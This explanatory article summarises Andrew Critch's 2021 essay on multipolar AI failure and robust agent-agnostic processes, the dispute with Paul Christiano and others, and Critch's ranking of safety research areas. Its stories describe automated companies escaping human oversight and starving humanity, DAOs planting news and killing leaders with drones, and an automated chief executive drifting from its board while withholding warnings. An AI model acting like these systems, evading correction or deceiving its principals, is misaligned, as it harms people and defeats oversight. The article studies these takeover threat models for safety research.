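# Andrew Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like": the argument, the dispute with Paul Christiano and the 2021 Review

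## Critch's concept and his stories of catastrophe

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is an essay about how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, posted it on 31 March 2021 to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss AI safety. In its stories, competition among automated companies or armed states kills everyone, although no single person or machine causes the extinction. The safety researcher Paul Christiano and several other commenters replied that the stories describe a familiar problem, in which AI systems do not do what their owners want. The thread became a dispute about what people entering the field should work on.

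Critch had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, and been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2020 he was at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Their dispute concerns *intent alignment*, the property of an AI system that tries to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still misjudge a situation or lose a contest. *Single-single alignment* is intent alignment between one AI system and one principal, such as a person or a company board.

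A *multipolar* scenario is a future in which several AI-enabled powers (firms, states or AI systems) coexist and none dominates, whereas in a unipolar scenario one does. *Take-off* is the period in which AI goes from useful to world-changing. A slow take-off gives institutions years to react, while a fast one may be over in months. Critch tells stories of both speeds but asks readers not to dwell on the difference, because he thinks the same kind of process can drive either.

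Critch had raised this worry before the post. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with one human stakeholder delegating to one AI system. They doubted that the world would stay this simple, because once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, the creators will have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. The result would be what they call multi/multi delegation, where many people or institutions hand tasks to many AI systems at once.

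ARCHES also contains an early version of the later stories, under the heading of economic displacement. In it, autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions, spread into mining and forestry, and eventually sustain an economy without people, who then have nothing to trade and so no influence over it. (Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with an argument of this kind in 1951.) The step from lost influence to extinction depends on a further premise, human fragility. People need oxygen, liquid water and digestible food within narrow limits, whereas machines can run on the sea floor or on Mars. An economy run without particular care for humans will therefore probably push some condition past what they can survive. ARCHES outlines economic displacement in only a few paragraphs, and an essay on research areas that Critch wrote in November 2020 contained no concrete extinction scenarios,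 but the 2021 post supplies them.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps, and that recovers when something disturbs one of them. Critch's illustration is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if you distract one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even if the people in front, who choose the route for those behind, change several times on the way.

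A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, and vice versa. A school trip on which one teacher rounds up the strays is robust to wandering pupils, but it depends on that teacher. A rumour is agent-agnostic because anyone can pass it on, but it isn't robust if one person's silence can end it.

Critch points out that persuading the whole group of walkers not to go to the restaurant is sometimes easier than keeping one of them away. He suspects that some routes to extinction are similar, in that aligning or shutting down one particular AI system or company would not prevent extinction, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. He therefore treats preventing dangerous RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules of interaction lead to which results.

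In Critch's account, a process recovers from disturbance through a *control loop*, meaning feedback that pushes it back on course. In his economic stories the loop is competition. A firm that automates less delivers later and charges more, so it loses business until it automates or closes. Humans are slow producers, so competition pushes them out. Anyone who identifies the loop can predict that human work and control will keep shrinking, without knowing which jobs will go first. Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and it probably would, since he claims that the process recovers from disturbance, not that it is immune to it.

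Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch thanks for his input on the concept, explained it in the comments as tkgilbert. He calls a setting agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. To understand a multipolar failure, Gilbert would look beyond the conduct of any one firm and ask whether the market has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulators are likely to be captured and whether unions exist.

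Critch sketches how one could call the process itself an agent with production as its goal. The RAAP would then be an agent whose boundary cuts across those of its "host" agents and which keeps functioning when somebody interferes with one of them. He advises against this usage because he expects it to cause more confusion than it is worth. His argument requires only that some control loops are not located inside any of the people, companies or machines that usually appear as agents in stories about the future.

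One older idea close to the RAAP is *structural risk*, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to describe harms that arise because technology changes the incentives and the environment in which people compete. They argue that in many such situations, a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Critch accepts this perspective but thinks it gives too little attention to the control loops that keep the slope steep. The two ideas differ only in emphasis, and a 2022 forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, notes that one of its own ideas is essentially the RAAP.

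In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes multipolar traps, in which competition for one thing rewards whoever sacrifices some other value to get it, until that value is gone. He names the trap after a demon because describing the system as an agent emphasizes how little it resembles one. *Notes From Moloch* excerpts the passage where he explains this. Critch omits the demon and adds that the participants are interchangeable.

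Alexander's later essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) comes closest to Critch's main story. In its example, one company buys steel and sells mining robots, another buys mining robots and sells steel, and the two could go on trading forever with no human customer. Alexander doubted that this would happen. The first companies must sell to people, the next to companies that sell to people, and so on, so a closed loop could form only by accident. He also expected superintelligence to arrive before anyone had built an economy around it. In Critch's story, the loop can form without an accident because fast companies have a reason to prefer trading with other fast companies.

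Critch's list of precursors also includes races to the bottom on safety standards among AI companies, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's short account of an ascended economy that market forces create, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* on how societies get stuck, and Charles Perrow's work on accidents in tightly coupled systems. He also cites Katja Grace's argument that a bad future could require both a misaligned AI and a user happy to deploy it. Critch does not think all RAAPs are bad, and he lists Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition among regulators as one he would welcome.

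### The Production Web

The first version of the main story, 1a, begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly. The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace some chief executives. Few firms hold back, because those that do lose ground.

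Then the automated firms begin to trade with each other. Critch places them in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with new "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds a mechanism in its retelling: a steel company's algorithm learns that automated suppliers answer in seconds and human suppliers in hours, so it shifts its orders to the automated ones. If enough firms do this, they form a cluster that buys from and sells to itself, which Critch calls a *production web*. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

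Each firm's goal is, loosely, to maximise production in its sector, but its real objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that training tuned for productive business practice. For a long time nobody has reason to complain, because goods are plentiful and very cheap.

Oversight fails gradually, partly because of that abundance. Banks are too slow for the web, so its members switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts don't stop the companies either, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are visibly better off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended, people depend on them for basic needs, and the companies no longer have to please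 anybody. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen dwindle until humans die out, although nobody in the story decides to kill them.

Critch then retells the story with some of the parts moved around.

| Version | What changes from 1a | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1b, engineering first | A coding assistant replaces engineers and some chief technology officers; negotiation software and a "manager assistant" follow | Firms that automate less fall behind; automated firms trade with each other; governments lose track; resources that humans need run out |
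| 1c, banks adapt | Some banks automate and keep the web's business; governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance | The same, and management still goes first |

The outcome in Critch's stories does not depend on the order of events. Management can be automated before or after engineering, and banks can be bypassed or join in. This illustrates agent-agnosticism well.

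The stories are very weak evidence that the real economy would behave as they describe, because Critch chose the endings. Version 1b reuses the text of 1a from the point where regulation fails. A test of robustness would need a disturbance that could have stopped the process but did not, and a writer can always make the disturbance fail. In the stories, firms also adopt the most efficient option promptly, which real firms often do not do.

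*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a conceptual analysis of failure pathways, helps to locate the gap. Its premise is that an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier and the loss of any realistic recovery each need a separate explanation. Version 1b varies only the beginning. Version 1c does more, since it lets governments push back and explains that they lose because countries compete for the companies' business. Some people in 1c ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do so short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The loss of recovery is the least supported step. All three versions simply state that the facilities have become too well defended and too necessary to stop.

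Critch later softened this part. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, retell the Production Web with an open ending in which humanity has to decide when and how to physically stop the machines. At best, there is a coordinated shutdown, followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, there is war with the automated companies, or humanity perishes before it can organise a defence. They also replace the companies' goal of "maximising production" with a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learns by imitating human business leaders. This blend is more plausible for software that began as a manager's assistant, but it makes the final indifference to human life a little harder to explain.

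### Faster versions

Version 1d compresses the economic story into less than three years. On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), software entities that find business deals, broker them by email and take a cut. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many can model human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. Between days 90 and 100, anonymous news sites run by some of the DAOs begin to leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

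In the second half of the year, one DAO builds free solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by month 12. Homeowners who might press for regulation receive cars and yachts. Early in year two, the DAOs broker global nuclear disarmament, using lethal drones against some of the more reluctant leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three DAOs agree to divide the planet into sectors, and the story ends the same way as the slow ones.

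Critch thinks factories of this kind are more likely under multipolar conditions, because competition selects for the fastest producers. But 1d is a less clean variant than the others, because it changes the speed, the kind of company and the means all at once. Its DAOs, which plant news and send drones to heads of state, also look much more like scheming agents than like firms under market pressure.

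*Flash War* is about military conflict rather than economics. Countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the other's arsenal, hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, the detection systems automatically retaliate against any perceived attack with all-out annihilation. In the second, human delegates watch the output under public instructions to do the same. One day country A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The human delegates make no difference because they have bad data and standing orders. Both versions involve the practice of deterring major threats with major threats.

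This war could also be called an accident, and Critch agrees that a less error-prone detector would make it less likely. But he argues that a detector error ends the world only where two distrustful states have already arranged to annihilate each other, so both "accident" and "RAAP" can describe the same event. Flash War illustrates agent-agnosticism (the replacement of people with machines) better than robustness, because a working detector would have prevented the war that day, and Critch does not describe a loop that would bring the war back.

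Real events give the idea some support. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No one firm was primarily responsible, though people could step in afterwards and reverse the damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation even though every train ran as its designers intended. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered. Both cases show that harm can come from interaction, but neither shows a process that resists correction for years, as the Production Web story requires.

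### Two explanations of the same disaster

Critch offers two ways to explain a human extinction like the one in his Production Web story. In the *agent-focused* explanation, the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity. Each played a significant part, though none was primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to ensure that all the agents have strong enough preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. In the *agent-agnostic* explanation, competitive pressure to produce gave rise to processes that took control away from humans and then drove them extinct. The natural remedy in this case is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting.

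Critch compares the two to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body. Neither refutes the other, and each suggests different places to intervene. He calls both types of intervention "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary".

The agent-agnostic remedy is much vaguer than the other, as Critch concedes. Someone would still have to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what its firms would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one. Gilbert suggests antitrust enforcement against AI firms on new legal grounds. Critch and Russell point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which classifies and tests products whose harms no individual consumer could detect. They note that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms in 2023.

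## Would well-aligned AI systems prevent the catastrophe?

Critch's critics accepted that competition can do harm. They doubted that it could kill everyone if each AI system were really working for its owner. Critch never set out his argument in steps, but it needs four premises, and commenters challenged all of them:

1. Each AI system satisfies its own principal.
2. Competition rewards principals who loosen their control.
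3. The principals cannot agree to stop.
4. Their separate choices add up to a disaster for all of them.

### Firms that stop serving their shareholders

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, wrote that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories do not pursue the goals of their users or owners, which would make this misalignment in the ordinary sense. Critch asked whether she inferred this from the bad ending or from a particular decision. The question was fair, because an ending that nobody wanted doesn't prove that any one system was misaligned. Christiano admitted that the stories describe few concrete decisions but still thought they strongly suggested misalignment.

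Christiano's argument starts from a firm whose AI is aligned with its shareholders. That firm would also automate fully, trade with the production web and produce about as efficiently as anyone else. He argues that competition explains why the firm produces and reinvests so much, but not why its shareholders don't get the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, an AI working for people who need them should put as much effort into securing them as its rivals put into building factories. He also asks why an AI that could see the disaster coming wouldn't explain it to the board. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the companies' true objectives as opaque, which Christiano read as a direct statement that the firms are misaligned. Critch would have said "imperfectly aligned", but he accepted "misaligned".

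Another commenter doubted that firms today aim to benefit their shareholders. The commenter argued that firms aim to raise the share price, and that a shareholder can own stock in a company that poisons her town, exploits her as a locked-in customer or ruins another company in her portfolio. This is a good reason to distrust share price as a goal for an AI, but it gives less support to Critch's premise, because a system that raises the share price while its shareholders die is not satisfying them.

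Critch answered Christiano with a story about an automated chief executive. It holds regular *alignment check-ins*, meetings in which the board corrects the chief executive's course. These keep its decisions closer to what the board wants, but they take time and make the company slower than its rivals. The board therefore tells it to hold fewer check-ins. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards are doing the same, though each wishes the others would stop. In Critch's account, the chief executive follows instructions throughout.

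Christiano called this a central example of misalignment. He said alignment research exists to prevent systems from keeping their owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting further from what the owners really want. He thought the machine learning systems of 2021 would behave this way if put in that job with no progress on alignment. He argued that someone who takes your belongings and won't return them when you ask is not working for you if only slow daily supervision can prevent this. Christiano wrote that the systems in the story could do much better for their principals, and that they know this but don't care.

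Christiano is more convincing about the story's ending. Fewer check-ins can explain why a firm's decisions get somewhat worse, but not why a chief executive says nothing when it understands that its owners are about to suffocate. An honest delegate would interrupt the board to warn them. The story works better if the system fails to foresee the harm, or foresees it and cannot prevent it alone.

One commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of check-in in mind. If one team can complete a check-in in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into the original training, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems grow more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too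 slow for a firm that wants to compete.

They also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch thought Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property, whereas he meant a matter of degree, which research can improve but never perfect. He considered it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, since 1 raised to any power is still 1, but 0.9999^(10^6) is about 4 × 10^-44.

As a model of AI safety, that calculation assumes that a million things must all go right, each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, and nobody can repair a failure. If people can repair failures, the same figures mean about a hundred mistakes to fix. If all million decisions depend on one system that has a 0.9999 chance of being sound, the chance that everything goes well is still 0.9999. Critch's arithmetic is a good warning against rounding up, but it doesn't show that small imperfections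 accumulate. To show that, he needs to explain why the errors all push the same way and why nobody corrects them.

Christiano was willing to discuss alignment as a matter of degree, and thought even a single scale was too simple. His objection still applies in those terms, because he held that Critch's story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned.

### What it costs to keep human values

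Critch argues that the errors would all push the same way because of competition. Christiano thought this conflicted with Critch's earlier claim that reliability can be treated as roughly the only factor in decisions to deploy technology, since the boards in the story choose less reliable systems because they are faster. Critch replied that reliability has to pass a threshold and that nobody maximises it beyond that. He expected the threshold to be "reliable enough to protect each stakeholder's competitive position", which is much lower than "reliable enough for humanity to survive". The reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves open how much a firm or country gains by stopping at the lower threshold.

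Christiano thought it gains very little. He imagined a world with an average savings rate of 99%, in which his own group saves only 95%. He wrote that the group's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

Christiano did not show his working, and the following check is not his. Suppose that wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. While the whole economy grows by a factor *G*, a group that saves a fraction *s* grows by *G*^(*s*/0.99), so its share changes by a factor of *G*^(*s*/0.99 − 1). With Christiano's numbers, the group keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of its original share. On this model, "about half" overstates the loss, and his case is slightly stronger than he claimed.

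| Group's savings rate | Fraction of its original share that it keeps | Growth of its own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | about 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 0.43 | about 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 0.11 | about 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 0.01 | about 100-fold |

The outcome therefore depends on the size of the cost. If keeping human values takes a few per cent of income, the people who pay it remain a major power while the economy grows enormously. If it takes half, they end up with a hundredth of their former share. The model ignores taxes, which Christiano said typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers. It also assumes that everyone earns the same return.

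Even the group that saves half ends up about a hundred times richer than it began. A falling share is dangerous mainly if the richer groups can take the land, water and air that the poorer one needs. Christiano similarly wrote that such competition most obviously does harm through insecure property rights or through war between blocs that save at different rates. He also considered whether a habitable environment might become very expensive relative to the economy, but found no version of this plausible.

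Critch agreed that supporting humans is a very small burden in the long run. But he thought that early in a multipolar take-off, entities interested only in power could quickly outcompete the others. Christiano asked him what would give those entities an advantage.

In reply, Critch described two competing cultures, A and B, that both have transformative AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture A' comes to prefer efficient business practices to those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A' makes A more productive, perhaps through fully automated companies, until A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over A', and B lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. The technology is aligned with the members of A', but they do not care enough about human survival.

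Part of the first premise no longer holds in this story, because the people who want humanity to survive no longer control the systems. The story also assumes that people who love power for its own sake have an advantage. Christiano had asked why they should beat people who love human flourishing and invest nearly all their money to have influence later. Critch answered that B's easiest way to gain influence will often be to copy A' or invest in it. Christiano agreed that A' would have an edge once that was true, but asked how A' had become so good at acquiring influence.

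Christiano himself suggested a possible source, an argument that groups with shared values coordinate better. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People with different values often can't trust each other's answers. For example, a monopolist would like to charge each buyer just under what the product is worth to them, but buyers have reason to understate that value. The monopolist therefore sets one profitable price, and some worthwhile sales never happen. Copies of one AGI have the same or nearly the same values, so they can ask each other and trust the answers. If they ran several merged monopolies, they could charge one another efficient prices. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that large organisations are also slow because their plans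 are complicated and hard to communicate, whatever their members want. After some discussion, Shah came to think that conflicting interests were the larger problem, while Dai remained somewhat unsure.

Critch adopted Dai's argument and called it an important RAAP. In his version, the parts of different cultures that handle production cooperate so well with each other that they overwhelm the cultures they belong to. But Dai's argument concerns agents with the same values, whereas the production web consists of separate firms that compete for profit. Christiano asked for a concrete case, such as why productive widget industries in the United States and China would coordinate with each other better than the two countries do. The industries might share what they know about making widgets, but an American firm that gave its knowledge to Chinese firms would lose ground to one that sold it. Selling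 it is also better for the United States, so competition selects for the behaviour that serves the host country.

Critch never supplied the mechanism in that exchange. He came closest when he said that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that competition would select the fastest and simplest negotiators, which would be less attached to human existence. The price agreement is plausible, but a firm devoted to its shareholders would sign it too. Such a firm would also use automated suppliers that answer in seconds, so their speed gives firms no reason to stop serving their owners. Critch then said that he planned to write a new post about the main confusions in the thread. The second premise is believable for small concessions, such as fewer meetings with the board, but Critch has not shown that competition rewards concessions large enough to kill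 the people who make them.

### Whether governments would stop the race

Critch called the boards' predicament a *bargaining failure*, an outcome they all like less than some agreement they could have reached. He regretted not using the phrase more often in the post. He mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle, because it can make it risky for competitors to agree to slow down.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about competition between advanced AI systems, argued that a few powerful states can overrule company boards. He put the US economy at more than $20 trillion, the combined economies of the US, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. He said AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less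 serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers are aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, leaders will learn that they are going to die along with everyone else. The advisers can also help a government stop a domestic company that threatens to overthrow it. The major powers are few enough to reach a deal with each other, and rich enough to accept large losses and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

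Shulman compared their motive to the wish to avoid nuclear war, and said that dealing with climate change at the best time takes more altruism. He conceded that this would change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it. In a later podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he declined to support voluntary pauses by AI companies but saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to "crunch time".

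This is the most damaging objection to the Production Web, because governments in that story notice the danger only after they have lost the means to act. Critch uses cultures A and B partly to get around the objection, by describing a change too gradual to cause alarm. But honest and capable advisers would presumably be good at noticing slow changes. Shulman's own earlier paper on societies of computer-emulated human brains, which Dai quotes, supports Critch better. In it, Shulman warned that if economies doubled in weeks, a country that restricted the most productive kind of digital worker might fall behind so fast that it dropped its rules. Even leaders who know the danger may find that the first one to act loses, at least until they have an enforceable agreement.

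Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would avoid a race to the bottom. Critch himself saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would progressively give up control over their technology and its safety until humans went extinct against their will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at no more than about 3%. He said both figures had fallen significantly over about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

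Shulman gave no number of his own. He said the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also considered it quite possible that a robot rebellion would involve software from more than one company or country. But he thought aligning each system reasonably well with its own principal would remove most of the risk, because the main danger of competition is that it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. Critch's 10% doesn't settle this, since it covers every such race, including those with misaligned AI systems. To answer Shulman, Critch would have needed to say how likely extinction is if the systems are aligned.

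Another commenter tried to describe a war that could happen without badly misaligned AI or leaders who knowingly gamble. In this version of Flash War, each country hands most military decisions to AI systems because its leaders wrongly believe the systems are extremely competent. The systems mean well but also overestimate their own competence. They recommend hair-trigger threats to their leaders and sincerely advise that this is the safest strategy. Something sets off the threats, and either the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene or the leaders decide that their best chance is to keep trusting the systems. Each side believes throughout that it is doing what is best for itself.

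Shulman found the delegation hard to believe. Leaders would have to hand over control completely and irreversibly to systems that were bad at the job, and an AI powerful enough to hold that position should be able to forecast the risk. Bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, but it shouldn't be much of a surprise. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems excel elsewhere and wrongly assume they were equally good at war. Competition might also rush leaders into deploying the systems, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

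This variant is a better counterexample than anything in Critch's original stories, because a well-meaning adviser can be wrong. Shulman's defence depends on the advisers being good forecasters as well as honest. This additional assumption may be reasonable for very advanced AI, but it is weakest in the early years, when systems may be good enough to win their leaders' trust but not yet good at predicting wars.

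### From separate choices to a common disaster

If the first three premises held, the fourth would require little more than a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Kosoy had acknowledged in her first comment that AI systems aligned to users with different interests might interact in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Critch replied that this was what he meant. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

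Critch and Christiano disagreed about how far the present economy already resembles the production web. Christiano remarked that Critch's reasoning seemed to apply equally to humans trading with each other, who mostly end up making things that people want. Critch thought we were on a slippery slope, and mentioned the many people who feel that their employers use them for purposes unconnected with their values. Christiano thought this showed that the economy serves some people better than others, which is a serious complaint but differs from the failure in the production web, where even the shareholders lose.

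One commenter offered a toy case in which two mostly aligned AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to control of resources, and the only equilibrium between them is a ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable. But the commenter doubted that an AI would play that strategy if it acted on what it predicted people would approve of. The commenter also argued that systems that bargain badly should be bad at acquiring resources too, so Critch needs systems that can bargain over some of their goals and not others. Critch did say that the machines would agree on simple goals such as production and fail to agree on complex ones such as safeguarding human values. The widget example had already left open why they would fail on the complex ones.

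The toy case also depends on the number of systems, as a rough calculation (not from the thread) shows. Suppose that a habitable Earth is worth one unit, and that each of *N* systems can grab one unit of resources by destroying 1/*N* of that habitability. A system that grabs then gains 0.1 and loses 0.9/*N*. With two systems the loss is 0.45, so both hold back. With ten it is 0.09, so each one grabs, and together they destroy the whole Earth for a gain of 0.1 apiece. The exact threshold depends on the units, but more parties generally make restraint harder, because each bears less of the damage it does.

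The 0.1 could also be the owners' own wish to get ahead rather than a defect in the machine. An intent-aligned system would faithfully serve that wish, so good alignment with individual owners does not rule out a shared disaster. With such alignment, disaster is much less likely where a few powerful parties can see what they are about to lose, as Shulman's governments can, than where thousands of companies each do a little of the damage and no government can restrain them.

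## What new safety researchers should work on

Critch and Christiano agreed that well-aligned AI systems might still bargain badly with each other, but they disagreed about how much attention new researchers should give that problem. The disagreement began four months before the post with *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), which scored ten fields by how much a contribution to each would help prevent an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

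### The ranking of November 2020

| Field | What researchers in it study | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | How to make a system's reasoning clear to humans | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
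| Fairness | How to make a system's decisions meet a definition of fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | How to pursue a task without causing unrelated harm | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several agents learn by trial and reward while interacting | 2 | 4 | 0 |
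| Preference learning | How to infer what people want in a form that can guide an AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | How to keep systems reliable in conditions unlike their training | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All scores are out of ten. A high neglect score means that technical progress falls far short of what Critch thought necessary, even if people talk about the field a lot. He called the scores entirely subjective. They rate a typical contribution, which anyone may use, including companies with no interest in preventing extinction.

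Critch gave intent alignment no score of its own because he thought there was too little published technical work on it to judge. The closest entry is preference learning, which he expected companies to use mainly for modelling customers and selling to them. He wrote that alignment research was generally unhelpful for similar reasons, since it makes powerful systems easier to launch, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use.

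Critch's case for the fields at the top depends on what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have some property, such as fairness. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away than if they are one year away, so technical researchers can help future regulators by finding solutions early. Fairness research helps meet a demand that already exists, and computational social choice would help meet a later one. Critch expected companies to sell alignable AI widely rather than hoard it. Events would then move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to police other algorithms, and someone would need to work out the rules beforehand. He valued interpretability partly because rival countries might find it easier to make treaties if they could see how each other's systems work.

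Critch had earlier given multi-agent reinforcement learning a score of only 2, although *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* recommends the field to researchers worried about extinction. He thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He made a partial exception for work on cooperation between separately trained agents, but even that could help machines collude and leave people out. He gave the field 6 for educational value because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. The later recommendation is consistent with these scores if he meant that newcomers should learn from the field and redirect it.

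Christiano commented that the essay left out the standard reason to work on alignment, which is that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to release systems that competently do what nobody wants. Critch had listed two other uses for alignment, as a metaphor for steering the global effects of AI and as a way to build powerful systems that make the world safer, and he considered the second close to taking over the world. Christiano thought that aligned AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements, which is nothing like a takeover. He also thought that once alignment works for one person, firms and governments could use the same techniques, and systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that computer scientists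 were the best people to do it.

Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society safer and might hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted AI systems to fit into society, meaning that outsiders should be able to see what a system is doing and that it is fair, because otherwise people would fight over it. This is a good reason to value transparency, but it doesn't justify a score of 1 for preference learning.

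Rohin Shah made a stronger objection by accepting Critch's own standard. He argued that most governance demands will be for AI systems with some loosely worded property. To meet such a demand, a developer has to decide which behaviour qualifies, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new conditions. The last two steps draw on work close to preference learning and on robustness, the two fields at the bottom of the table. Another commenter added that better alignment methods would strengthen the demand that companies stop releasing products that do things literally no one wants.

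Koen Holtman questioned whether regulators were waiting for technical research. He had worked for a medical equipment company, where developers had to document every step for auditors and the regulator could keep a product off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to other AI companies without any advance in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. If he is right, Critch's highest-scoring fields matter less for regulation than their scores in the table imply.

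### Who would do the work anyway

In the 2021 thread, Critch made a narrower claim than in the essay. He said that one more deep-thinking researcher would reduce risk more by working on how AI-enhanced companies and countries can bargain, cooperate and govern each other than by making alignment cheaper or easier. He meant people not yet working on alignment. He told Christiano several times that he was not asking him to stop his alignment work, and he did not want to convert other alignment researchers unless the new subject naturally interested them.

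Critch's main reason was that almost nobody worked on cooperation or multi/multi delegation, while almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment. He expected this neglect to last at least another three to five years. He expected large technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what they want, and said he would change his mind if they stopped. He also thought the neglected problem was important in itself, because relations between companies and countries will influence what they want their AI systems to do.

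Christiano gave four reasons why companies' future spending did not make alignment a poor choice:

1. Few people were working on alignment in 2021, so a few more would be a large proportional increase.
2. If huge investment was coming, early work would have extra influence, since it is hard to expand a field very quickly.
3. AI might progress so fast that nobody could solve the problems just in time without some earlier understanding.
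4. Many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appear to do a good job and pass the best audits humans can understand, so commercial pressure might not produce safe levels of alignment.

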